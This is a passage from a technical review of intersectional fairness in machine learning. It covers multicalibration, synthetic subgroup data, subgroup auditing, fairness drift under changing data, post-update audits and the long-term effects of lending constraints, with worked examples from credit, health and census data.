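Exponentiated gradient reduction worked much better. It trains a series of models, increases the penalty for whichever gaps remain after each one, and combines the results. It raised the ratio for older Asian men to 99%, and the other subgroups ended up between 100% and 117%. The F1 score fell to 93% of its original level. Adding more corrections did not reliably help. Also altering the features beforehand and post-processing the predictions afterwards lowered the ratio for older Asian men to 78%.

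### Multicalibration

The methods above try to equalise rates between subgroups. Multicalibration instead requires a model's predicted probabilities to be accurate within each of many groups, which may overlap. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them ALL* (Halevy, Hou and Badrinath, 2025) credits Hébert-Johnson and colleagues with introducing it in 2018.

A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match the actual rates, so that about 20% of the people it assigns a 20% risk go on to have the outcome. It can be calibrated for a large group but not for a smaller group within it. Suppose a model assigns a 20% stroke risk to 1,000 women, and 200 of them later have a stroke, so the prediction looks accurate. If 200 of the women are Black and 60 of these have a stroke, their rate is 30%, while the rate for the other 800 women is 17.5% (140/800).

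Multicalibration sets a tolerance, written α, and requires that for every listed group S and every level of predicted risk v,

|average prediction − actual rate| ≤ α, among members of S whose predicted risk is v.

The correction uses records held back from training. It finds a group and risk level where the error exceeds α, shifts those predictions by the error, and repeats until no such case remains. With α at 2 percentage points, it would first raise the Black women's predictions from 20% to 30%. The remaining 800 women at the 20% level would then have an actual rate of 17.5%, an error of 2.5 points, so the next step would lower their predictions to 17.5%. The correction then applies the stored shifts to new people's predictions.

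Multicalibration does not produce equal treatment in the sense of demographic parity or equalized odds. If Black women's recorded stroke rate is higher, multicalibration gives them higher predicted risks, and more of them will pass any common cut-off. This is desirable if a high score leads to care. The method also treats the recorded outcomes as correct, so if doctors miss strokes in Black women, its predictions will reproduce that error.

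Multiaccuracy is weaker, requiring only that the average prediction in each group match the group's actual rate. A model could satisfy it by overestimating the risk for half the group and underestimating it by the same amount for the other half.

Halevy and colleagues tested multicalibration on models that predicted employment and income, using US survey data from the ten most populous states in four different years. They checked up to 81 groups at once, defined by race, disability and combinations of the two. Up to 55 of these groups each made up no more than 0.25% of the population, and the smallest had about 30 members on average.

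When Halevy and colleagues corrected for all the groups, the worst group's calibration error fell by roughly 17% for employment and 20% for income, judging from the published scores. Balanced accuracy fell by no more than 1.25%. But correcting for disabled people alone made that group's calibration worse. They suggest that one fixed shift suits a small racial group better than a large and varied group such as disabled people.

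The correction also needs its own data. The researchers set aside a quarter of the training records for it, a serious loss for a group with only 30 members. They therefore tried combining the correction with mixup, which trains a neural network on blends of random pairs of records. Unlike SMOTE, mixup blends the outcomes too, so a record that is 70% a person with a job and 30% a person without one gets the outcome 0.7. With mixup added, the worst error fell by about 21% for employment and 24% for income.

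Fair Mixup, a method designed to improve fairness, made the results worse. It pairs members of a minority with everyone else and penalises differences between them. It had worked before when applied to one large minority at a time. Halevy and colleagues attribute much of the decline to its balanced training batches. When a batch can include only as many people from the majority as from a tiny minority, the model learns less about both.

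Multicalibration algorithms may often be unnecessary. Halevy and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hansen and colleagues in which ordinary models of tabular data were often reasonably well multicalibrated already. Applying the algorithms did not help the worst-served group for neural networks, random forests or logistic regression, but it did for decision trees and two other kinds of model. Simpler recalibration methods sometimes did nearly as well.

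### Synthetic records from parent groups

SMOTE can create only records that lie between existing members of a subgroup, which adds little if the subgroup has a dozen people. *Synthetic Data Generation for Intersectional Fairness by Leveraging Hierarchical Group Structure* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2024) instead draws on data from larger groups, called the subgroup's "parents", each defined by leaving out one of the subgroup's attributes. Black men under 45, for example, have three parents: Black men, men under 45, and Black people under 45.

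To create a record for the subgroup, the method draws one record with the desired outcome from each parent and combines them. In the simpler of its two versions,

new record = λ₁ × (record from parent 1) + λ₂ × (record from parent 2) + λ₃ × (record from parent 3).

Training chooses the weights λ so that the new records resemble both the subgroup and its parents. All subgroups share the same weights because many have too few records for separate weights to be estimated. The records must be lists of numbers, so a language or image model first converts each text or photo into such a list.

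The researchers measured the false positive rate in the best-served and worst-served subgroups.

| Dataset and method | Best-served | Worst-served | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, no correction | 18% | 46% | 81% |
| Hate speech, adversarial debiasing | 18% | 48% | 79% |
| Hate speech, records from parents | 6% | 36% | 81% |
| Anxiety, no correction | 25% | 51% | 63% |
| Anxiety, adversarial debiasing | 27% | 55% | 63% |
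| Anxiety, records from parents | 13% | 35% | 60% |

On both datasets, the synthetic records reduced false positives even in the worst-served subgroup, so the gain did not come from levelling down. On the hate-speech data, the gap between the best-served and worst-served subgroups grew from 28 to 30 points because the best-served subgroup improved slightly more. Someone who judged the method only by that gap would reject it, although it wrongly flagged fewer people in both subgroups.

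It is less clear that the choice of parents matters. As a check, Maheshwari and colleagues created records for each subgroup from the parents of its opposite, so that the records for young Black men came from white women, older women and older white people. This worked almost as well. On their index of unfairness, where lower is better, the hate-speech model scored 0.46 without correction, 0.27 with the proper parents and 0.29 with the unrelated ones. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from more varied training data. In a set of celebrity photos, however, the proper parents began to work better than the unrelated ones as the researchers added more attributes.

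### Voting over altered copies of a person

*Diversity Drives Fairness* proposes FairHOME, a method for organisations that cannot retrain a model. It changes the model's inputs instead. For each applicant, FairHOME makes one copy for each other combination of protected attributes and leaves all other features unchanged. The model makes a decision for the original and every copy, and FairHOME uses the majority decision.

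Suppose a non-white woman applies for a loan. The model would reject her application and would reject the same application from a non-white man, but would approve it from a white man or a white woman. FairHOME rejects an application only if more than half of these four decisions are rejections, so with a tie it approves hers.

The method evaluates the same set of versions for applicants who differ only in race or sex, so their own race or sex no longer affects the outcome. The lender does not need to know these attributes, which is an advantage over group-specific thresholds. But the model must use them as inputs, because otherwise all the versions get the same decision and the vote changes nothing.

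Across six datasets and four kinds of model, FairHOME reduced six measures of intersectional unfairness by 47.5% on average, compared with 37.9% for FairMask, the best existing method. The widest gap in positive predictions fell from 19.5 to 11.6 points, and accuracy fell only from 79.4% to 79.1%.

The gains varied widely between datasets. The widest gap in true positive rates fell from 32.2 to 6.8 points with logistic regression on the Adult data, but stayed at about 9.5 points with a random forest on the credit card data. One would expect this pattern if the first model relied heavily on the protected attributes and the second hardly used them.

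FairHOME changes only the protected attributes, so the effects of past discrimination on other features remain. Chen and colleagues also tried adjusting the correlated features, using linear regressions to estimate how each one depends on the protected attributes. This reduced the widest gap in positive predictions by 61%, compared with 41% for the simpler version, but reduced the gap in true positive rates by 41%, compared with 48%. They kept the simpler version as the default. On COMPAS, where three attributes give eight subgroups, the gap in positive predictions with logistic regression fell from 51 points to 27, which is still large.

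### Searching millions of subgroups

Training can also penalise unfairness to all subgroups at once. *MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) penalises any statistical dependence between a model's predictions and the full combination of attributes. The calculation requires each small batch of training records to include members of every subgroup, which becomes impractical as the number of subgroups grows.

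Kearns and colleagues avoided this with a game between two models. A learner trains a classifier, an auditor looks for the subgroup it treats most unfairly, and the learner then adjusts the classifier to treat that subgroup more fairly. In the *Diversity Drives Fairness* comparison, this approach narrowed the widest gap in positive predictions by 35% and the widest gap in true positive rates by 24%. However, the auditor may miss the worst-treated subgroup.

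Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, replace the auditor with a more thorough search. Mixed-integer optimisation solves problems in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Here, a 1 or 0 records whether a characteristic such as "female" or "over 60" is part of a subgroup's definition. Given enough time, the solver can prove that no other subgroup fares worse. Training then works as follows:

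1. Find the most accurate classifier, with no fairness constraint.
2. Search for a subgroup whose unfairness exceeds the permitted limit.
3. If there is one, add a constraint for that subgroup and find the best classifier again.
4. Stop when the search finds no more violations.

The method was tested on five prediction tasks from California census data. One task had 12 protected attributes, which define about 56 million subgroups if each subgroup can be defined by any number of them. Training never needed constraints for more than 47 subgroups, because fixing the worst cases brought the rest within the limit.

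The guarantee is weaker than the number of subgroups suggests, because Němeček and colleagues use Kearns and colleagues' measure, which gives small subgroups little weight. For false positives, the condition is

(subgroup's negatives as a share of all records) × |subgroup's false positive rate − overall false positive rate| ≤ 0.01.

If a subgroup's negatives make up 5% of the records, its false positive rate can differ from the overall rate by 20 percentage points. Many of the 56 million subgroups contain no training records. Each person belongs to 4,095 subgroups, so the 10,000 training records can cover at most 41 million.

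In training, the classifiers kept to the limit almost exactly, with a modest loss of accuracy. On new records they often exceeded it, mostly by less than half. Kearns and colleagues' method sometimes exceeded the limit even on its own training data. In separate audits, the solver usually found subgroups with more bias than their auditor did, so a classifier that passes their audit may still exceed the limit.

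Training takes a lot of computing time. Němeček and colleagues allowed four hours for each simple linear classifier, and more complex models remain difficult. The search for the worst subgroup is much faster, and engineers could use it on its own to audit a model they trained another way.

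## Corrections that go out of date as the data change

Reweighting, threshold adjustment and the other corrections rely on quantities that engineers measure once, in past data. When the population changes, those quantities become wrong, but the model keeps running as before. This may have happened in the FairSelect stroke study.

Suppose a lender scores applicants from 0 to 1. Group B's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and group A's are spread evenly from 0 to 0.8. The lender wants to select 20% of each group, so it sets a cut-off of 0.80 for B and 0.64 for A, whose top 20% score between 0.64 and 0.8. A few years later, A's scores have the same distribution as B's. With the old cut-offs, the lender now selects 36% of A and 20% of B.

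A single cut-off of 0.80 would have selected nobody from A at first, but it would now select 20% of each group. The correction removed a 20-point gap when the lender introduced it, and now creates a 16-point gap in the other direction.

### Three kinds of change

Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, define covariate shift as a change in people's features X that leaves Pr(Y | X, A) the same. In lending, where Y is repayment and A is group, this means that different people apply, but applicants from the same group with the same features repay as often as before. Label shift is a change in base rates that leaves Pr(X | Y, A) the same, so the people who repay still resemble earlier repayers from their group. John (2025), in *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift*, describes concept drift as a change in the link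 between features and outcomes, so that the same income or job goes with a different chance of repaying.

These changes can have the same effect on base rates but different effects on fairness. Suppose the lender's score is each applicant's probability of repaying, and A's scores average 40%, so its original base rate is 40%. Each change in the table raises that rate to 50%, and the lender keeps its old cut-offs.

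| | Base rate | Selected | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group B throughout | 50% | 20% | 36% |
| Group A before any change | 40% | 20% | 36% |
| A, change in who applies: scores now run from 0 to 1 | 50% | 36% | 59% |
| A, change in the base rate: more people repay, but repayers and defaulters have the same scores as before | 50% | 23% | 36% |
| A, change in what the features mean: applicants with any given score are 10 points more likely to repay | 50% | 20% | 33% |

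The change in who applies makes the cut-offs wrong for both demographic parity and equal opportunity. The change in the base rate affects only demographic parity, as it did at the mortgage bank. The change in what the features mean leaves selection rates equal, but the lender's scores are now 10 points too low for everyone in A.

Kamiran and Calders's weights depend on base rates, so all three changes make them wrong. If the groups are the same size, the weights are 1.125 for A's repayers and 0.917 for its defaulters, and 0.9 for B's repayers and 1.1 for its defaulters. A lender that retrained on new data with these old weights would give A a weighted base rate of 55% and B one of 45%, although the real rates are now equal.

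Adversarial debiasing stores its correction in the model's parameters. Changes in the data could weaken the correction, and engineers could not repair it by replacing a single number.

### Stable gaps in census data

The most reassuring evidence comes from Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*. They used a large annual US census survey, so all the changes in the data were real. They trained a model on the 2014 data to predict who earns more than $50,000, then tested it without correction and with each of three corrections: one that altered the data, one that constrained the training and one that set group thresholds.

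Between 2014 and 2018, accuracy fell slightly, but the equal-opportunity gap stayed nearly constant with and without the corrections. The same was true of the demographic-parity gap, for predicting income and for four other tasks, such as predicting employment.

The effects of moving a model between states were much less predictable. When Ding and colleagues trained a model in one state and tested it in the others, both accuracy and the gap between racial groups could go up or down. Thresholds that achieved parity in one state could fail to do so in another. Training and correcting a separate model for each state kept the national gap below one point and raised accuracy to 80.2%, from 79.2% with a single national model.

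Chen and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They measured which variables had changed most in the same census data. Within a state, the share of people with high incomes changed much more from 2014 to 2018 than the features did. Between states, features such as race and working hours changed much more. The change over time was therefore mostly label shift, which would explain why equal opportunity stayed stable.

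Demographic parity can also stay stable under label shift. If both groups' base rates rise by 3 points, and each group's true positive rate is 50 points above its false positive rate, both selection rates rise by 1.5 points and the gap between them stays the same. Chen and colleagues also showed that the parity gap between men and women could grow by 2018 for classifiers trained on a single state's data, so the national result does not guarantee stability in every state.

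### Fairness drift among surgical patients

Clinical researchers call it "fairness drift" when a model's performance changes differently across groups (*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*). In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) looked for it using data on 1.74 million operations at US veterans' hospitals. They trained random forests on 2013 data to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then tested them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The data reflect real changes over that period, including the disruption of the pandemic.

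In the pneumonia model, accuracy fell for both Black and white patients, but it fell further for Black patients. Specificity, the share of patients without pneumonia whom the model correctly classed as low-risk, also fell further for Black patients. Between women and men, the gaps in accuracy and specificity widened for all three outcomes. The models had started out 9 to 13 points more accurate for women, so accuracy for men probably fell further behind.

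Differences in calibration between Black and white patients were mostly stable. In the pneumonia model, the calibration gap between the sexes narrowed without any intervention, but only by levelling down, as predicted risks became less accurate for men and stayed about as accurate for women.

These results do not contradict the census study. Davis and colleagues covered ten years instead of four, and the clearest drift was in accuracy and specificity, which equal opportunity does not measure. A lender that tracked only true positive rates could miss a growing gap in false positives.

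The study's models had no fairness correction, so it shows that gaps can drift but not how quickly a correction loses its effect. It also analysed race and sex separately, so a gap specific to Black women could have grown without appearing in the results.

### Limiting the damage in advance

If engineers can say how far the data might change, they can calculate how large a gap could become. For label shift between two groups, Chen and colleagues proved that

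new parity gap ≤ old parity gap + b_A × |TPR_A − FPR_A| + b_B × |TPR_B − FPR_B|,

where b is the largest expected change in a group's base rate. The lender's original false positive rates are 9.3% for A and 4% for B. If either base rate could move by 10 points, the parity gap could grow by at most 0.1 × 0.267 + 0.1 × 0.32, or 5.9 points. The gap reaches this limit only if the base rates move in opposite directions. A more accurate classifier has a larger difference between its true and false positive rates, so its parity gap is more sensitive to changing base rates.

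Under covariate shift, each group adds √(β(1 − β)) × s to the limit. Here β is the group's original selection rate, and s is the standard deviation, across the old applicants, of the ratio of how common their features are now to how common they were before. If β = 20% and s = 0.2, the group adds 8 percentage points. The formula does not work for the opening example of the lender, because the old data contain nobody from A with a score above 0.8, so calculating the ratio would require dividing by zero.

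In the census data, the label-shift limit was higher than the actual change over time, but of the same order of magnitude. The covariate-shift limit on demographic parity between states was useful only for some cut-offs. Both limits depend on a guess about how much the future will differ from the past.

Engineers can also train a model to be less sensitive to changes in the data, as *Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2023) proposes. The parity gap on new data is at most the old gap plus the amounts by which the two groups' average predictions move. Nobody knows in advance how the data will change, but any change affects the model's loss in the same way as some change in its parameters. During training, the method therefore finds the small parameter change that would move each group's average prediction most, and penalises that movement.

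The table shows the gaps, in percentage points, between the shares of men and women predicted to have high incomes after real and simulated changes in the data. Jiang and colleagues simulated changes by drawing training and test records from different parts of the Adult data.

| | Real: 2016 to 2018 | Real: Michigan to California | Simulated: mild | Simulated: strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3.3 | 5.2 | 15.1 | 15.2 |
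| Penalty on the parity gap | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Parity penalty plus robust training | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.8 |

All three corrections still reduced the gap after the data changed. Robust training reduced it most for the change over time and the mild simulated change. Adversarial debiasing reduced it most for the other two, but lost more accuracy. Jiang and colleagues attribute the weaker results under strong simulated changes to an approximation in their method that holds only for small changes. The comparison includes only the gaps after each change, so it does not show how much less effective each correction became.

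### Retraining on old or recent records

Engineers can retrain the model and recompute the correction, but they have to decide how much old data to keep. Suppose the lender has five years of records, with the same number in each year, and A's base rate rose from 40% to 50% just before the latest year. A's base rate over all five years is 42%, so weights computed from them would still treat A as the lower-rate group. The latest year alone gives the correct rate, but a subgroup with 60 records over five years would have only about 12 in that year.

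In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) compared these choices on real data from 496 children and young people with type 1 diabetes. A logistic regression predicted which weeks would include repeated episodes of very high blood sugar. The researchers divided each of four datasets into six batches by date, then simulated a hospital that updated its model after each batch. The table shows the average equal-opportunity gap in percentage points.

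| Training data | Sex | Age | Caregiver's education | Caregiver's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First batch only, never retrained | 21 | 16 | 25 | 19 |
| Latest batch only | 13 | 17 | 20 | 19 |
| Random subset of all past records | 17 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| All past records | 16 | 12 | 17 | 17 |

On average, training on the latest batch produced the smallest gap for sex, but wider gaps than using records from the whole period for the other three attributes. Bilionis and colleagues conclude that it consistently widened the gaps, which their averages for sex do not support. The random subset was about as large as an average batch but did nearly as well as all the records, so covering a longer period seems to have mattered more than having more data.

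But each batch contained only about 17 to 30 patients, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. These models also had no fairness correction.

Retraining a model can change decisions about people whose circumstances have not changed. Up to 7% of predictions switched between high risk and low risk from one update to the next. Predictions were unstable for 5.4% of patients from lower-income households and 3.6% of those from higher-income ones.

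Smaller updates can also affect fairness as a side effect. Davis and colleagues also tested a system that monitored calibration across all patients and adjusted the predicted risks when calibration worsened. Over ten years it adjusted the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. For readmission, the adjustments returned the accuracy gap between the sexes to near its original size. For mortality, they only slowed the gap's growth, and for pneumonia they had no effect on it.

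In the pneumonia model, the adjustments improved calibration more for men than for women, so the calibration gap between them in later years was larger than with no adjustment. Men accounted for 91% of the operations, so a system that monitors everyone together responds mostly to errors in men's predictions.

Training on newer data does not necessarily narrow the gaps, either. Ding and colleagues trained models to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, one on about 50,000 records from 1994 and another on 1.6 million records from 2018. The true positive rate was higher for white people than for Black people by 11.5 percentage points in the 1994 model and 14.8 points in the 2018 model. The comparison is rough because the data came from different surveys and $50,000 was a much higher income in 1994.

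### Weights from moving averages

Reweighting can adapt continuously if the newest records count most. Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers*, replace each share in Kamiran and Calders's formula with an exponential moving average and set upper and lower limits to prevent extreme weights. After each record, a typical moving average becomes

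new average = (1 − λ) × old average + λ × latest value,

where λ sets how quickly it forgets. Suppose λ is 0.01 and A's base rate jumps from 40% to 50%. After 100 more applicants, the estimated base rate would be about 46%. A larger λ would catch up sooner but make the weights noisier.

Small subgroups make this trade-off harder. With λ at 0.01, the average is about as precise as an ordinary average of 199 records. A subgroup that makes up 1% of applicants would contribute about two of those records, so its weights would change sharply with almost every new member.

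Inácio and colleagues tested the method on simulated loan applicants in 16 scenarios with different levels of prejudice and group representation. Compared with no correction, the weights made decisions modestly fairer in most scenarios. Training with a demographic-parity constraint was the fairest method in 15 of the 16. Prejudice and representation stayed fixed within each scenario, so the experiment did not test how well the weights adapt to changes in discrimination.

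### Monitoring a model in use

Corrections can be updated only if someone notices that the data have changed. Lenders can compare old and new data with the population stability index, which divides a variable into ranges and adds up (new share − old share) × ln(new share/old share) for each range. In a study of loans from 2015 to 2024, John treats values above 0.25 as meaningful change. John describes the dataset only as "built to capture how real credit systems behave", so it is unclear whether the loans were real.

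A general alarm of this kind can miss a change that matters for fairness. In the opening example, the share of A's scores above 0.64 rose from 20% to 36%. With two ranges, above and below 0.64, the index for group A is 0.13, but if A makes up a fifth of applicants, the index for all applicants is only 0.005. The lender would do better to track each group's selection rate directly.

Selection rates can be calculated immediately, but error rates can't be calculated until outcomes are known. A lender may not know for years whether a borrower repaid. By the time a gap in true positive rates can be measured, the model may have made thousands more decisions.

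Engineers also have to choose how long a period to measure over. *Online Fairness-Aware Learning with Imbalanced Data Streams* (2021) warns that gaps that are negligible at the time can add up to serious discrimination. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications a month from each group and approves about 20%, with a 2-point gap between the groups' approval rates. The standard error of one month's gap is 1.8 points, so the gap looks like chance. Over five years of data, the standard error falls to 0.23 points and the gap is unlikely to be chance, but by then the disadvantaged group has received about 1,200 fewer loans.

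The paper therefore measures fairness from the start of the data stream and adjusts the decision boundary to offset the accumulated gap. But a cumulative measure reflects new problems slowly. If a 10-point gap appeared after five fair years, the cumulative gap would be less than 0.2 points a month later. Offsetting past gaps also means favouring some of today's applicants because the lender turned away other members of their group years ago.

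Monitoring does not determine what to do once a gap appears. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* leaves open when a change in fairness should lead a hospital to suspend a model. A model's own decisions can also cause some of the changes, which complicates the question further.

### Checking whether an update narrowed the gap

The EU's AI Act provides for continued monitoring of high-risk systems after release. In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Ceross and Zhu (2026) examined how reliably an audit can compare an updated model with the original. They warn that a false report of a smaller fairness gap could discourage further investigation.

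Both models make predictions for the same people, whose records the engineers did not use in any update. For each period, the auditor subtracts the size of the original model's gap from that of the updated model's, then averages the results over all periods. A negative average means updating narrowed the gap on average.

Chance inflates measured gaps, as Lum and colleagues showed, and it inflates small ones most. Suppose the original model has a true positive rate of 50% in both groups, while the updated model has rates of 50% and 55%, so the update has widened the actual gap by 5 points. If an audit samples 500 people with the relevant outcome from one group and 2,000 from the other, the original model will show an average gap of about 2 points by chance alone. The updated model's gap is large enough for chance errors to nearly cancel, so the audit will show an average increase of about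 3 points rather than 5. Averaging over ten such periods makes the estimate more stable, but it stays centred on 3.

The method for calculating uncertainty also affects an audit's conclusion. Auditors can turn bootstrap results into a "percentile" interval, which spans the middle 95% of the resampled estimates, or a "basic" interval, which reflects that range around the original estimate. If the estimate is −2 points and the percentile interval runs from −3 to +0.5, the basic interval runs from −4.5 to −1. The intervals are equally wide, but only the basic one excludes zero.

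Ceross and Zhu compared the two in 2,000 audits of simulated update histories, with 1,250 people per period. They counted an audit as conclusive if its whole interval fell within one of three ranges: an increase of more than half a point, a decrease of more than half a point, or a smaller change in either direction.

| | Percentile interval | Basic interval |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals that contained the true change | 92.20% | 84.55% |
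| Correct conclusions | 78 | 376 |
| Wrong conclusions | 3 | 43 |
| Inconclusive audits | 1,919 | 1,581 |

The basic interval led to nearly five times as many correct conclusions, but also 14 times as many wrong ones, including 13 false reports of a narrower gap. The ranking of the intervals varied across simulations, so Ceross and Zhu do not recommend one for all audits. They advise auditors to justify their method for the particular data and to set the smallest change that counts before seeing the results.

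Whether an update appears to narrow or widen a gap can depend on how the audit weights its records. In a comparison using census records from 29 states, updating an employment model narrowed the gap in false positive rates between Black and white people by 0.7 points when every record counted equally. With the survey's weights, which reflect how many people each record represents, the gap widened by 0.5 points. The false positive rate for Black people rose in both calculations, so reporting only the narrower gap would have hidden that increase.

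## Decisions that shape the next round of data

The decisions themselves cause some of the changes that make a correction outdated. A lender learns whether people repay only if it gives them a loan, so its decisions determine which outcomes enter the next set of training data. Its decisions also change the applicants, because someone who defaults on a loan will have a lower credit score the next time they apply.

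When a model underestimates applicants and the lender rejects them, the error can persist indefinitely because the lender never sees whether they would have repaid. Suppose a lender approves anyone its model gives at least an 80% chance of repaying. The model gives people with short credit histories a 70% chance, but 85% of them would repay. The lender rejects them all and collects no repayment data on them, so retraining cannot correct the estimate. If the model instead predicts 85% for a group in which only 70% repay, the lender can detect the error because it gets about 60 defaults in the first 200 loans when it expected 30.

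### Corrections fitted to accepted applicants

A fairness correction fitted to such records can still leave people whom earlier decisions disadvantaged at a disadvantage. Suppose groups A and B have equally good applicants, and the scores of those who would repay are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups. In the past, a lender approved applicants from A who scored above 0.2, but required more than 0.6 from B. An engineer now picks cut-offs that approve 75% of the recorded repayers in each group.

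| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of recorded repayers | 0.2 to 1 | 0.6 to 1 |
| Cut-off that approves 75% of them | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Share of all reliable applicants above the cut-off | 60% | 30% |

The new rule satisfies equal opportunity exactly in the records. Among all applicants, however, a reliable person from A is still twice as likely to get a loan as a reliable person from B. The ratio was the same under the old cut-offs, when 80% of reliable applicants from A and 40% of those from B got loans. A single cut-off for everyone would have closed the gap.

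Kallus and Zhou call this residual unfairness and prove that its size depends on how far each group's true positive rate changes between the records and the full population (*Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, 2018). Here the rate falls by 15 points for A and 45 for B, which leaves a gap of 30. In Kallus and Zhou's simulation of 100,000 loan applicants, the disadvantaged group fared worse under every equal-opportunity rule with a true positive rate between 58% and 95% in the records.

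No gap remains if past decisions depended only on group membership. A lender that approved a random half of A's applicants and a random tenth of B's would have few records from B, but they would be representative of B's applicants. Past decisions usually depend on other features too, and the choice of features can reverse the direction of the gap. Kallus and Zhou removed some people from credit card records and examined the effect on equal-opportunity rules. Removing the tenth with the lowest incomes disadvantaged younger people over a wide range of cut-offs, while removing the tenth with the lowest income per dependant disadvantaged older people.

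Their main test used records from New York's stop-and-frisk programme, in which police stopped and sometimes searched people on suspicion of a crime. They trained a model to predict who was carrying a weapon and set a separate threshold for each racial group so that the model wrongly targeted 11% of innocent people in every group in the records. A second version, which satisfied equalized odds, wrongly targeted 14%. They then estimated these rates for the city's whole population.

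| Innocent people wrongly targeted, citywide estimate | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 15% |
| Black | 14% | 17% |
| Black Hispanic | 15% | 19% |
| White Hispanic | 20% | 22% |
| Other | 16% | 17% |

These estimates rely on the strong assumption that residents of a given race and precinct resembled the people stopped there in every other respect, including "furtive movement" and the other recorded reasons for suspicion. The researchers made this assumption because they had census data on race and neighbourhood but no record of the other features for people the police did not stop.

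A lender is in a better position because it usually keeps the applications it rejects. It can estimate each applicant's past chance of approval and weight the accepted records by the inverse of that chance. If the lender approved one in five applicants of a certain kind, each approved applicant's record counts five times. Unlike Kamiran and Calders's weights, these make the accepted applicants resemble everyone who applied. The method fails if past decisions used information missing from the files, or if the lender never approved anyone of a particular kind. In the example above, no weighting of the accepted records could represent B's applicants below 0.6.

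*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) instead predicts the missing outcomes and allows for the likely error in those predictions. In partly simulated tests, its method nearly matched the fairness and performance of one with access to every outcome.

### When a loan lowers a credit score

Even with complete records, a constraint that equalises decisions today can leave a group worse off tomorrow. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled one round of lending in which repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. If p is the chance of repayment, the expected change is

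75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150.

A borrower's credit score rises on average only if their chance of repaying is above two thirds. A borrower with a 60% chance loses 15 points on average, and one with an 80% chance gains 30. People who don't get a loan keep their existing score.

A bank needs a higher chance of repayment to profit from a loan than the borrower needs to benefit from it. If a default costs the bank four times what it earns on a repaid loan, it makes money only on people with more than an 80% chance of repaying. Without a fairness constraint, it therefore lends only to people whose scores should rise. A constraint that makes it lend more to one group first adds people with a chance between two thirds and 80%, who gain on average although the bank loses money on them. It then adds people below two thirds, whose scores will tend to fall.

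Suppose a disadvantaged group has 1,000 applicants. Of these, 100 have a 90% chance of repaying, 200 have a 75% chance, 300 have a 60% chance and 400 have a 40% chance. The bank lends to the safest applicants first.

| Share of the group that gets a loan | Lowest chance of repayment among borrowers | Average score change across the group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (no constraint) | 90% | +5.3 |
| 30% | 75% | +9.0 |
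| 60% | 60% | +4.5 |
| 80% | 40% | −7.5 |

If demographic parity leads to a common lending rate of 30%, the disadvantaged group's average score rises as much as it can. At 60% the score still rises, but less than it would have without the constraint, and at 80% it falls. The bank chooses the common rate that earns it the most across both groups. The smaller the disadvantaged group, the closer that rate will be to the one the bank would choose for the majority alone, so small groups face the greatest risk of too much lending.

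Equal opportunity often expands lending less than parity does, but it can also expand it too much. It can even reduce lending to the disadvantaged group if the unconstrained bank already approved a larger share of that group's reliable applicants than of the other group's. Liu and colleagues found cases in which parity helped and equal opportunity harmed, and cases in which the opposite happened.

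They then applied the model to the 2003 credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used, comparing Black and white Americans. Demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score when a default cost the bank four times the profit on a repaid loan, but not when it cost ten times the profit. At the higher cost, the bank breaks even only at a 91% chance of repayment, so the lending rate that demographic parity sets for both groups stays low. Equal opportunity did not lower the Black group's average score in either case. The scores and repayment rates were real, but the score changes of 75 and 150 points were assumptions, and the study did not follow any borrowers.

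The case for a constraint is stronger if the bank underestimates the group. Suppose the 300 people to whom it assigns a 60% chance of repaying really have a 75% chance. Lending to 60% of the group then raises its average score by 14.6 points instead of 4.5. A rule that would harm a group with accurate records can therefore help one whose records are wrong from the start.

Liu and colleagues also suggest dropping the comparison between groups and maximising the disadvantaged group's expected improvement, within a limit on the bank's lost profit. In the table, that would mean lending to 30% if the lost profit stayed within the limit. This approach requires a reliable estimate of how a loan affects people, which is harder to get than a count of approvals.

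### Simulations over many rounds

D'Amour and colleagues extended the lending model to 100 rounds, as Srinivasan explains in *ML-fairness-gym* (2020). They compared a bank that maximised profit with one that also had to satisfy equal opportunity. The constrained bank gave the disadvantaged group significantly more loans, but the gap in credit scores grew wider than under the profit-maximising bank. Which policy was better for the group depends on whether access to loans or creditworthiness matters more.

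The simulation also showed that true positive rates can be equal in every round but unequal overall. Suppose a bank approves 50% of reliable applicants from both groups in the first year and 90% in the second, so an audit of either year alone would find no gap. If group 1 has 100 reliable applicants in the first year and 300 in the second, the bank approves 320 of the 400, or 80%. If group 2 has 300 in the first year and 100 in the second, the bank approves 240 of the 400, or 60%.

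She, Biswas and colleagues (2025), in *FairSense*, tested which assumptions matter most by running simulations under many combinations of settings.

| | Lending | Opioid risk scores | Predictive policing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations tested | 768 | 168 | 105 |
| What varied | Lending rule, cost of a default, effect of repayment and default on scores | Type of model, doctors' cut-off, how patients respond | Share of crimes that police discover inside and outside predicted hotspots, size of the area affected |
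| Measure of unfairness | Gap in loan approvals between Black and white applicants | Gap in average risk score between men and women | Uneven allocation of police between districts |
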